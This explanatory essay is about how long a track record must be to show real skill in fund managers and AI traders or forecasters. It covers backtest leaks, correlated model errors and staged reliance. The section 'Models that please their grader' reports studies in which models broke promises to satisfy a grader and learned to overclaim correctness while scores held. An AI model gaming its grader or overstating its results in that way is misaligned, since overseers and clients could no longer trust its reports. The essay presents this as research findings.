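An investor can shorten the wait by borrowing to hold more of the fund, which enlarges a steady 4% lead. With the best amount of borrowing and normal luck, the manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would typically reach twentyfold in about 24 years instead of 76. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (Young and Foster, 2011) likewise finds that its test loses little power at strict significance levels.

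But the calculation must include the cost of insuring against losses larger than the investment. Foster and colleagues could price that insurance for Berkshire because options on its shares trade publicly. After this cost, investments at five levels of borrowing grew 1,057-fold on average, which lowers the maximum chance of such a result without skill to about 0.1%. The researchers could not make this calculation for the Piggyback fund because its hidden losses can't be insured. A private hedge fund with no options on its shares would face the same obstacle even if its manager were honest.

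Selection can weaken even this evidence. Foster and colleagues chose Berkshire because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 companies, the correction is to multiply the probability of 0.00095 by 500, which gives 0.475. Someone who had picked Berkshire in 1976 would not need this correction.

### When to require it, and what positions can show

A test this strict makes sense when a client can't see what a manager owns, the manager can borrow or sell options, and a collapse would be ruinous. A pension plan about to put most of its money into a secretive hedge fund is in this position. If it invested only 2% of its money, it could reasonably accept weaker evidence, because it could lose no more than that.

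The twentyfold test is too strict for an ordinary fund that owns many listed shares, publishes its holdings, and doesn't borrow or sell options. Such a fund can do badly, but it has no hidden way to lose everything while its benchmark does well, so the shrinkage formula is a better guide. Failing the twentyfold test also doesn't show a lack of skill, since a manager with a true lead of 4% a year would have only 2.2 times as much money as the benchmark after twenty years.

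A fund's positions can reveal in a day a risk that might not show up in its returns for decades. In the $100 million example, a list of positions after the third step would show $110 million in safe assets and a promise to pay out the same amount if the index fell. A client could see the danger without any record of returns. For a more complicated fund, an analyst could calculate what the current positions would lose if shares fell by 30% or borrowing became much more expensive.

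Foster and Young point out that an imitator needs to hold the options for only one day in each reporting period, so a year-end list of holdings could miss them. They also credit the finance professor Andrew Lo with showing how a manager can get the same payoff through other trades, with no option appearing on the list. A client therefore needs the full history of trades, an explanation of the strategy, and someone independent to check both. Managers who fear that clients will copy their good ideas could show the details to an auditor who keeps them secret. These checks would reveal how much the fund could lose, but evidence of skill would still have to come from the returns or from tests like Iskoz and Wang's.

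Forecasters can hide risk as well. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 10% every year and another says 0%. As long as the event doesn't happen, the careless forecaster gets a perfect Brier score of 0 each year and the accurate one gets 0.01, so the careless forecaster has a 59% chance of being ahead after five years. Averaging over hundreds of questions will correct this if their outcomes are independent, but not if they all depend on the same rare crisis. A user who can see every probability, not just the average score, can check how often the forecaster says 0% and whether the same event would make all those answers wrong.

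## What the records of AI traders show

In July 2026, Alexander reported claims by founders of two AI forecasting companies, Preseen and FutureSearch. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The other said a market-neutral portfolio, designed not to rise and fall with the market, was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both claims.

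### The $35 account

Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000. If Kalshi's prices are fair, the chance of doing this is at most about 1 in 57,000 however someone bets, by the same reasoning as in the twentyfold test.

That would rule out luck for an account chosen in advance, but people heard about this one because it did so well. If a million people each gambled $35 as boldly as they could, up to about 17 of them could reach $2 million by luck. Preseen's contest results make luck a less likely explanation, because a merely lucky gambler would be unlikely to have them as well. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, reports that the company's bot came first of 164 in a Metaculus contest in the fall of 2025, before it placed third in the Metaculus Cup.

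Agarwal, who led an investment in Preseen, puts the Kalshi winnings at roughly $1.9 million and says that the founder Theo Summer made them before the company existed. Agarwal doesn't show the trades. To check the claim, an outsider would need:

- every deposit and withdrawal, since later deposits would make the growth look larger than it was
- every bet, with its time, price and size
- the results of any other accounts that Summer or his AI used
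- the profit from a simple rule on the same markets, such as always betting "no", because the 1 in 57,000 limit assumes that no such rule makes money

Even a genuine record might be of little use to a client, because a skilled trader can run out of profitable places to put money, as in Berk and Green's model of mutual funds. The founder reportedly said that his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi, and that people with similar AIs were starting to compete for it.

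### What FutureSearch has published

FutureSearch has published much more about its trading. These were its results in August 2026:

| Portfolio | Money | Started | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Simulated | February 26, 2026 | +49.8% |
| Kalshi | Real | June 9, 2026 | +5.9% |
| Polymarket, another prediction market | Simulated | April 24, 2026 | −19.6% |
| US shares | Simulated | August 5, 2025 | +27.5% (S&P 500: +23.5%) |

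When FutureSearch started betting on Kalshi, its *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* described profit as an unambiguous test, because the portfolio would rise if the company's forecasts were better than the market's and fall if they were worse. The company's largest win shows how luck can distort this test. In a simulated bet on the election for mayor of Seoul, FutureSearch bought 29,566 contracts against the favorite at 10 cents each. The favorite lost, and the bet made $26,609. But FutureSearch had forecast an 87% chance that the favorite would win, compared with the market's 90%. By that forecast, the expected profit was 0.13 × $29,566 − $2,957, or about $890, and the rest of the gain was luck.

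The three prediction-market portfolios started with $100,000 each and had gained about $36,000 in total. Without the Seoul bet, they would have gained about $9,500.

The other wins are also less independent than they look. Eight of the twenty largest depended on the conflict between the United States and Iran, including separate bets that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would not return to normal by the end of May or by the end of June. Seventeen of the twenty were bets on "no". Someone who expected little to change might have won many of the same bets without ever making a detailed forecast.

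The share portfolio is a better test in one respect, because FutureSearch fixed its forecasts on August 5, 2025, so they could not have used later information. It forecast the revenue, profit margins and shareholder payouts of every S&P 500 company through 2035, then bet on 51 companies it considered undervalued and against 231 others. *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and a yearly alpha of 21% for the portfolio as of May 2026. By August 10, the ratio had fallen to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51, and the alpha to 10.9%. The portfolio's lead over the index was 4 percentage points.

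The portfolio also wasn't market-neutral in practice, since its beta was 0.51. Market movements alone would give it a standard deviation of 0.51 × 13.3 = 6.8 points. Its actual standard deviation was 14.5 points, so other causes contributed √(14.5² − 6.8²) = 12.8 points. An alpha of 10.9% over one year then has a t-statistic of about 0.85, and about one unskilled portfolio in five would do at least as well. The figures leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them. FutureSearch also does not subtract the return to value shares, which a portfolio of "undervalued" companies may well hold. One year of share prices can't show whether its forecasts for 2035 are any good.

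### How a backtest can leak the future

Live trading records build up slowly, so most evidence about AI traders comes from backtests. A backtest is worthless if the trader has information that wasn't available at the time of the trade, and small errors in the data are enough to let that information in.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, demonstrates this with a simple rule. It buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat earnings estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. Wang ran the rule on 2026 data in two ways (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent):

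| Treatment of headlines | Trades | Average profit per trade |
|---|---|---|
| Match headlines to prices by date, and trade from one close to the next | 444 | 32.0 basis points |
| Use the minute of publication, and trade from the next market opening | 458 | −6.7 basis points |

The US market closes at 4:00 p.m., and many companies report their results shortly afterwards. If a headline appears at 4:05, a dataset that records only dates will pair it with that day's 4:00 price. The backtest then buys at a price from before the news came out and counts the jump that the news caused as profit. Wang found 178 headlines from after the close. Trades on them earned an average of 103.0 basis points with the timing error and lost an average of 8.3 without it.

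Statistical corrections do not catch leaks of future data into a test. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay deliberately gave a strategy each share's next-day return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, and it passed the deflated Sharpe test with the highest possible score of 1.00, because luck and repeated attempts could not explain such a result. The data held back for a final check contained the same leak, and the ratio there was 51.5. A ratio of 35 would make any reader suspicious, but a smaller leak that produced a ratio of 2 could easily pass for skill.

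Another problem with testing language models on past events is that they may have memorized the outcomes. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. A model that searches the web during a backtest can also find pages written after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one test of an AI forecaster in which leaks affected 1.65% of the search results.

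An evaluator can look for signs that a model remembers the answers. FutureSearch did this for 2,386 questions asked as of late April and May 2026, because the training data of one model it tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, ran to May. The model could not name the winners of five hard-to-guess events from that month. Its lead over other models was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended, and it did not make unusually many near-certain forecasts. These results make it unlikely that the model remembered the answers, though FutureSearch notes that a more recent model may still search better because its training data includes recent news.

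### Wang's 91 test runs

Wang built a backtest that combines several protections against look-ahead. Each AI agent could hold up to ten of 56 large US companies and made decisions after every fifth trading day. The test worked as follows:

1. The agent sees a headline only if it appeared before the decision, and its orders go through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.
2. Each period runs both with real names and "blind", with disguised companies, dates and prices.
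3. After a run, the software replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then rebuilds what the agent saw up to that day. If anything has changed, information from the future had reached the agent.

Wang tested the last step by planting 48 leaks in recorded runs. The step caught all 48 when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, but missed 12 when they were at fixed points in the period.

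Six models from four companies traded through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026, when the market rose 12.1%. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha after Wang subtracted the returns from exposure to the market, small companies, growth and momentum. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, measured by the absolute size of each part.

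Any one of these runs is weak evidence. The typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 5% would have had only about a 10% chance of a significant result. The average across all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group are unlikely to have had useful skill.

Wang also compared each of the agents' 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random company from the same sector. On average, a run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, compared with an expected 50th for a run with no skill. The active traders preferred shares with good news, but a share's news score had almost no relation to its returns over the next week. In a separate test, two of the models earned about as much without the headlines as with them.

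The agents also timed the market badly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. In 2022 all six models lost less than the market on average by keeping more than half their money in cash, so their smaller losses don't necessarily show skill.

### Luck inside the model

Researchers can see a kind of luck in an AI trader's record that they can't see in a human's, because they can run the same model again over the same days and it will make different choices. In Wang's test, two runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

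If the results follow a normal curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies that a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. To tell apart two models whose true returns over the period differ by 2 points, a researcher would need about 42 runs of each for an expected t-statistic of 2. So leaderboards that run each model once mostly can't rank models with similar true returns.

Extra runs are easy to add, but they average out only the model's own randomness, not the luck that all the runs share by trading in the same market over the same period. A thousand runs over 2026 would still be weak evidence of how a model would do in other years.

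### Whether stronger models would do better

Wang tested small and mid-size models, from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, rather than the strongest available. Stronger models forecast better. On FutureSearch's 2,386 questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.142, where lower is better. Wang's agents answered a single prompt at each decision and could not search or do further research. They traded the largest US companies, whose prices probably adjust to news fastest. The results are good evidence against simple agents that read public headlines, but a strong model with its own research tools could do better.

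Gençay tested a different use of AI, in which a model designs trading strategies instead of making each trade. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies using data from 2017 to 2021, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 86%, below the usual 95% threshold. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy earned 4.7% in total, while holding all the shares in equal amounts earned 40.8%. A search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also failed, and its best strategy lost 29% in the later period.

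### What most published tests leave out

Many papers report much better results than these. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked the evidence behind 91 papers on AI trading, 75 of which included a trading test:

- The median test covered 12 months, and a quarter covered six months or less.
- 51% of the tests deducted no trading costs, and only 9% estimated costs from market data.
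- In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training data ended. All but one of these lacked any of the controls for look-ahead that Zhang counted.
- 23 papers reported a number of trials, but in 13 of them it was the number of times the researchers had rerun one strategy, which doesn't show how many strategies they had tried.

Only 13 papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. Over 12 months, that corresponds to a t-statistic of 2, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. The best of ten unskilled strategies would have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on average over the same period, so testing even a modest number of strategies without reporting them could explain much of the median result.

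Zhang used language models to classify the papers and sells research tools in this field. The papers came from a curated collection, so the percentages may not hold for all research on AI trading. But Zhang fixed the method in advance, published the supporting quotations, and reported that three of the five predictions failed, which makes the counts more credible. The counts show that most of the evidence is too weak to tell whether the strategies are good or bad.

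AI traders' advantage tends to shrink in longer tests. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called FINSABER and used it to rerun published strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares and funds. One system they examined, FinCon, had originally reported results for about eight months, from October 2022 to June 2023. According to Zhang, the strategies' reported advantage largely disappeared in the longer test. The models' training data covered most of those twenty years, which should have improved their results if it had any effect. Memory therefore can't explain the worse results, but a favorable choice of dates and shares in the original tests could.

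### Models that stop at a given date

A twenty-year test would be far more convincing if the model's training data included nothing about those years. Researchers can arrange this by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then replaying the following years day by day.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, whose earliest version was trained only on text written before 2000. Having it trade through a replay of 2000 to 2025 would produce a 26-year record in a short time. A trader with an information ratio of 0.5 has about a 72% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 over 26 years, compared with 34% over ten years.

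These models also let researchers measure how much memory inflates a backtest, and the results so far differ. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used one to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. Its predictions produced a Sharpe ratio comparable to that of leading models without a date limit, so they concluded that look-ahead bias was modest. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found a significant effect. Models whose training data covered the test period gained an extra 26.4 basis points of return for each standard deviation of their signal. He, Lv and colleagues note that the bias depends on the model and the task, so finding little bias in one backtest does not rule it out in others.

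Models with a date limit have serious weaknesses as a way to judge an AI advisor:

- **They are much less capable.** The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes them smaller than even the smallest model in Wang's test. There is also less text to train on from before an early cutoff. A poor record would reveal little about a modern system, and a good one would belong to a different model from the one on sale.
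- **They are laborious to make.** *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that each cutoff requires careful selection of text and a new round of training. The cheaper alternatives are to tell an ordinary model to ignore later events, which doesn't reliably work, or to hide names and dates, which can remove useful meaning.
- **They remove only one kind of look-ahead.** DatedGPT's trading signal had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 without memory of the outcomes, but mistimed headlines and trading costs can still flatter such a result. When Wang used an AI model to rate the tone of headlines, 82% of the top-rated shares changed each day, and a cost of 2.7 basis points per trade would have wiped out the gain.
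- **The researchers still know what happened.** They can still try many prompts and trading rules on the same 26 years and report only the best.

The replayed years also had few AI traders. A strategy that reads news quickly might have worked well in 2005 but might earn nothing now that many competitors do the same.

### AI agents trading live

Live trading avoids look-ahead because future prices aren't yet available. The largest public record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026). It spans about six months but consists of two separate experiments. One lasted 21 days, and the other had run for 69 days and was still running when the paper was written.

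In the first, from February to March 2026, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, and an AI agent traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies in each. The median account ended with about half its value, and 16% made a profit. Fees of 2.3% on every trade would have made it hard for anyone to profit. The accounts also provide less evidence than 3,505 independent traders would, because every agent used the same model and many made the same choices. On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same currency within a single hour.

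The second experiment began in June. Several hundred agents, mostly with simulated money, made bets with borrowed funds on the prices of cryptocurrencies and other assets. Over four days in August, they made a profit on 41% of their 353 completed trades, compared with 50% for human customers of the same exchange. That gap would be more than three standard errors if the trades were independent. But 78% of the agents' bets were on rising prices, compared with about 60% of the humans', so a bad week for the market would hurt the agents more. If the agents' trades had a correlation of just 0.05, the 353 trades would provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones, and luck could explain the gap.

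The longer record, from June 8 to July 26, is stronger evidence against the agents. They lost $217,000 in total and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. The simulation also ignored how large orders move prices, which made their results look better.

Poor risk control caused much of the loss. The agents typically borrowed enough to make bets five times as large as the money behind them, whether prices were calm or volatile. The exchange forcibly closed 3.2% of positions because their losses had grown too large, and these positions accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades. Most of them involved one combination of user-chosen settings, so the record reflects the users' choices as well as the model's judgment.

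Barton and colleagues also gave 416 of the recorded situations to several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. This is some evidence that a stronger model alone would not have fixed the results, at least for trades lasting hours. However, 416 cases may be too few to reveal a small advantage.

Another live test has had better results. Since April 2025, an AI system has searched the web each trading day and rated every company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. Its 20 highest-rated shares did better than the index, but the system couldn't tell future losers from average companies. It made its ratings before the outcomes were known, so neither memory nor mistimed headlines can explain its success. But the portfolio of those 20 shares gave more weight to larger companies, so a few technology giants could account for much of the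 gain.

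## How long an AI advisor's record must be

Suppose a city asks an AI advisor 20 yes-or-no questions a year about its long-term plans, such as whether a reservoir will run short or a new rail line will cover its costs. The city finds out ten years later whether each answer was right. If the results are independent, how long will it take the city to tell an advisor that is right 60% of the time from a coin flip?

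A coin's share of correct answers over n questions has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √n. An advantage of 10 percentage points equals two standard errors when n is 100. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the city needs more:

results needed = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − p₀)]²

Here p is the advisor's true accuracy and p₀ is the benchmark's. With 60% and 50%, the formula gives 194 results. The total time is then

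years = results needed / judgments per year + delay

At 20 judgments a year, 100 results take five years of advice plus a ten-year wait, or 15 years in all. Collecting 194 results takes almost 20 years. This table shows the years needed for 80% power under other conditions:

| True accuracy | Results needed | 20 a year, 1-year delay | 20 a year, 10-year delay | 200 a year, 10-year delay | 20 a year, 30-year delay |
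|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 40 | 49 | 14 | 69 |
| 60% | 194 | 11 | 20 | 11 | 40 |
| 70% | 47 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 32 |

Asking more questions shortens the years of advice needed but not the delay, so the total wait is always at least as long as the delay. A more accurate benchmark also lengthens the wait. If a simple rule such as "expect no change" is right 55% of the time, the city needs about 770 results, and more than 48 years, to show that an advisor that is right 60% of the time beats it.

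The city does learn something earlier. Suppose it starts by thinking the advisor is equally likely to be 60% accurate or no better than a coin flip. If 12 of the first 20 answers are right, the chance that the advisor has skill rises from 50% to 60% by year 11. If 60 of the first 100 are right, the chance reaches 88% by year 15.

Before year ten the record is nearly empty, and the few results can mislead. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. An early count therefore includes only questions that resolved "yes", so an advisor who always said "yes" would look perfect. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used test set had resolved early in this way. The city can avoid this error by waiting until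 each question's deadline to score it, even if the answer is known sooner.

### Asking thousands of questions at once

An AI advisor may be able to build a record faster than a person can. It can answer 10,000 questions in a day, while a careful human forecaster might manage a few hundred in a year. Its owner can store the model unchanged, so the system people consult later is the same one that built the record, whereas a fund manager will have changed after twenty years. The owner can also run each question many times to average out the randomness in the model's answers.

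These advantages are large when questions resolve quickly. An AI advisor that answers 10,000 varied questions today could have a strong record in a year if the questions resolve by then, but if they take ten years to resolve, asking more of them doesn't shorten the wait. Models trained only on older text could be tested immediately on the decades that followed, but they are much weaker than the systems people would consult.

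Questions asked on the same day are also affected by many of the same later events. If their results have an average correlation of 0.01, the effective-number formula makes any number of them worth at most 100 independent ones, which is barely enough for an expected t-statistic of 2 and fewer than the 194 needed. With a correlation of 0.005, the city would need about 6,400 questions to get the equivalent of 194. Nobody has measured this correlation for ten-year questions. It is probably higher than for questions about the next few months, because economic growth, wars and new technology have more time to affect everything else.

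Shared luck can also put the wrong advisor at the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues give the example of September 2024 questions about American politics and the economy in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. Suppose the two candidates are equally likely to win, and each event has a 90% chance of happening if one wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win says 90%, and can expect to score 0.09 if that guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler averages 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster. But if several AI systems gamble on each candidate, one of them will almost certainly finish first.

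Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters from several starting dates, so that no single event decides every result. For ten-year questions, five periods that don't overlap would take fifty years.

### Many copies, few opinions

A popular AI advisor can seem to have a longer record than it does. Suppose 1,000 cities ask copies of one model whether borrowing costs will fall, and the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.95. Their answers provide about as much evidence as 1.05 independent answers. If all the copies correctly predict a fall, the company selling the model could truthfully advertise 1,000 successful clients, although the model made only one good judgment.

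Models from different companies share errors too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the three were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters.

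The 0.77 correlation overstates how far the models made the same mistakes. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which includes luck that no forecaster could avoid. Two people who correctly gave every coin flip a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither made a mistake. The human range comes from other research, and the models are old and could not search for news. Still, the models did share a mistake, since all three tended to overestimate how often events would happen.

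*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) shows how shared errors limit the benefit of combining disease forecasts. Combining many models' COVID-19 forecasts would have reduced the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent, but it reduced the error by only 34%. A client who wants a second opinion should therefore look for a model that makes different mistakes. In tests reported in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its errors were the least correlated with the others'.

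### When a new version takes over

A more pessimistic view is that no AI advisor will ever have a long enough record, because developers replace their models within months and the city's questions take ten years to resolve. When the first results arrive in 2036, few people will still be using the model that made the forecasts.

The city could keep using the old model, but its knowledge would become outdated. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025), Dai, Teehan and Ren tested models on questions generated from daily news. Accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as the events moved further from the models' training data. Letting the models look up articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. The exact size of the decline is doubtful, because Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such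 as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Still, one would expect any advisor who stopped following the news to become less accurate.

The city would then have to choose between an out-of-date advisor with a record and a current one without. The choice is less stark if the new version can inherit part of the old one's record. Suppose the true accuracies of two successive versions typically differ by d (the standard deviation of the change). The old version's n results then tell the city as much about the new version as this many results of its own:

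inherited results ≈ n / (1 + n × d² / 0.25)

The 0.25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no result when the chance of being right is near 50%.

| Typical change between versions | Inherited from 100 results | Inherited from 1,000 results | Most that any record can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 86 | 385 | 625 |
| 5 points | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 points | 20 | 24 | 25 |

The changes add up over many versions. If the developer replaces the model ten times before the results arrive, and each replacement independently changes its accuracy by about 5 points, even an enormous record is only as informative about the current version as ten of that version's own results. This estimate assumes that improvements and declines are equally likely. Newer models usually forecast better, so an old record may understate a successor's skill, but a model that is better on average may not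 be better on the city's questions.

The city can find the largest possible change in accuracy without waiting ten years, by asking both versions the same 1,000 open questions and comparing their answers. When the two agree, they will both be right or both be wrong, so their accuracies on the 1,000 questions can differ by at most the share on which they disagree. If the old version is 60% accurate and the new one gives the same answer 96% of the time, the new one is between 56% and 64% accurate. A much better version would have to disagree with the old one often, so the city could rely less on the old record when judging it.

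*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared the wrong answers of many models, provides some direct evidence that related models behave alike. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. This supports letting a model inherit a close relative's track record, but it does not show how often one model failed where the other succeeded. Family names are also an unreliable guide to which models behave alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99% of their shared misses, although neither company had announced a link between them.

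### Models that please their grader

Even a long record for a single version may not show how that version behaves when nobody will score its answers. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. A model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. Both usually lead to the same answers, because graders mostly reward good work.

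Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model mainly follows its developers or its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the developer's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. A model that mainly follows its developers should be more honest after training on the first set, and one that mainly follows the grader should be more honest after the second.

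They tried this on unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

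The later version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. Since both versions came from the same training run, this also weakens the case for letting a later version inherit an earlier one's record. Comparing their ordinary test scores might not reveal such a change. In the experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct, and in some cases their ordinary scores stayed the same or rose as the shortcut spread.

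Grader-pleasing is less of a problem when forecasts are scored against real events, because a model then scores well mostly by being right. Developers can't train a model on outcomes from 2060, so training it to give advice about 2060 has to rely on people or other models to judge which advice looks good. The model may then learn to give convincing advice instead of accurate advice. Suppose it is 60% accurate on questions that events will soon settle and 52% accurate on the rest. A record of 10,000 short-term questions could measure the 60% precisely but would not show that the model is less accurate on long-term questions.

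It is unclear how common this problem is. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they may not represent the models people use. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Good habits can also carry over. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training OpenAI models on realistic scenarios improved their behavior well beyond the subjects covered in training.

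Researchers are now trying to predict which habits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because guessing what the grader wants helps with every task, while a trick for passing coding tests helps only with coding. If the argument is right, general advisors are more prone to reward-seeking, since they need varied training. But the argument rests on a toy mathematical model, and researchers did not find the effect in Olmo 3, so varied training does not always produce it.

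A client can partly protect itself by scoring advice that the model gave in ordinary use. The city could keep all its conversations with the advisor and score a random sample years later, without announcing in advance which ones. That record would reflect the advice the city relies on more closely than any contest results would.

### Checking advice before the outcome

People often trust advice without waiting to see how it turns out. They can accept a proof that a computer has checked without knowing the mathematician's track record. An engineer can also check much of the advice about a flood barrier, though less conclusively, by going through the arithmetic, looking up the sources, and seeing whether the conclusion changes if construction costs rise by a third.

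The city can also ask the advisor to divide its advice into claims that can be checked early, such as how much the barrier will cost, how fast the sea will rise over the next five years and how often storms will close the harbor. By the earlier formula, the city needs about 107 results to tell whether the advisor is right about such claims 90% of the time or only 80%. At 20 results a year with a one-year delay, collecting them would take a little over six years, compared with almost 20 for the ten-year judgments.

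An advisor can be right about most individual claims and still give unsound recommendations. If a recommendation is sound only when five independent claims are all true, and each has a 90% chance of being true, it has only a 59% chance of being sound. The advisor may also have left out the claim that matters most. Sea levels in 2031 are weak evidence of whether an ice sheet will start to collapse in 2050, and an advisor who forecasts the first accurately may not be able to forecast the second.

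Checking the reasoning is harder when the advisor knows more than the client. Other AI systems can help check it, but they may miss the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the human majority 91% of the time.

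Kohli's result is a reason not to treat nine approvals as nine separate checks, although the task was not forecasting and the models may sometimes have had a defensible reading that most people did not share. Still, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion made forecasts more accurate in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model. The survey also describes an experiment in which people forecast better with an AI assistant even when its instructions made it overconfident. A client can therefore benefit from an advisor that does not deserve complete trust, as long as the client still makes their own judgment.

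### Relying on an advisor in steps

A client can also start with small decisions and rely on the advisor more as results come in. Utah is doing this with Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, which is easier than prescribing a new one.

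If the AI makes no serious errors with 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit is 0.6%. A 3% rate would be far too high for a dangerous drug, but may be tolerable for a skin cream when a doctor checks each prescription. The doctors' reviews mainly measure whether the AI agrees with doctors, so they would not reveal errors that doctors make too.

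FutureSearch likewise traded on Kalshi with simulated money before it bet real dollars there.

Starting with small stakes can make sense even when a client has serious doubts about an advisor. In a long series of bets that each double the stake or lose it, a client who wants the fastest long-run growth should stake a share of 2p − 1 of the money, where p is the chance that the advice is right. For an advisor known to be 60% accurate, that share is 20%. If the client thinks the advisor is equally likely to be 60% accurate or no better than a coin flip, p is 55% and the share is 10%. After 60 correct answers out of 100, it rises to about 18%. A client who suspects that the advice may be worse than a coin flip should stake less, possibly nothing.

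The client should set the conditions for each step in advance. Metaculus recommends fixing the scoring method before any data arrive, because once people know the results they can usually find a method that supports the outcome they prefer. Checking the record repeatedly also raises the chance of mistaking luck for skill. An unskilled advisor has a 2.5% chance of exceeding a t-statistic of 1.96 in a single test, but about a 7% chance of exceeding it at least once if the client tests the growing record after each of five equal batches.

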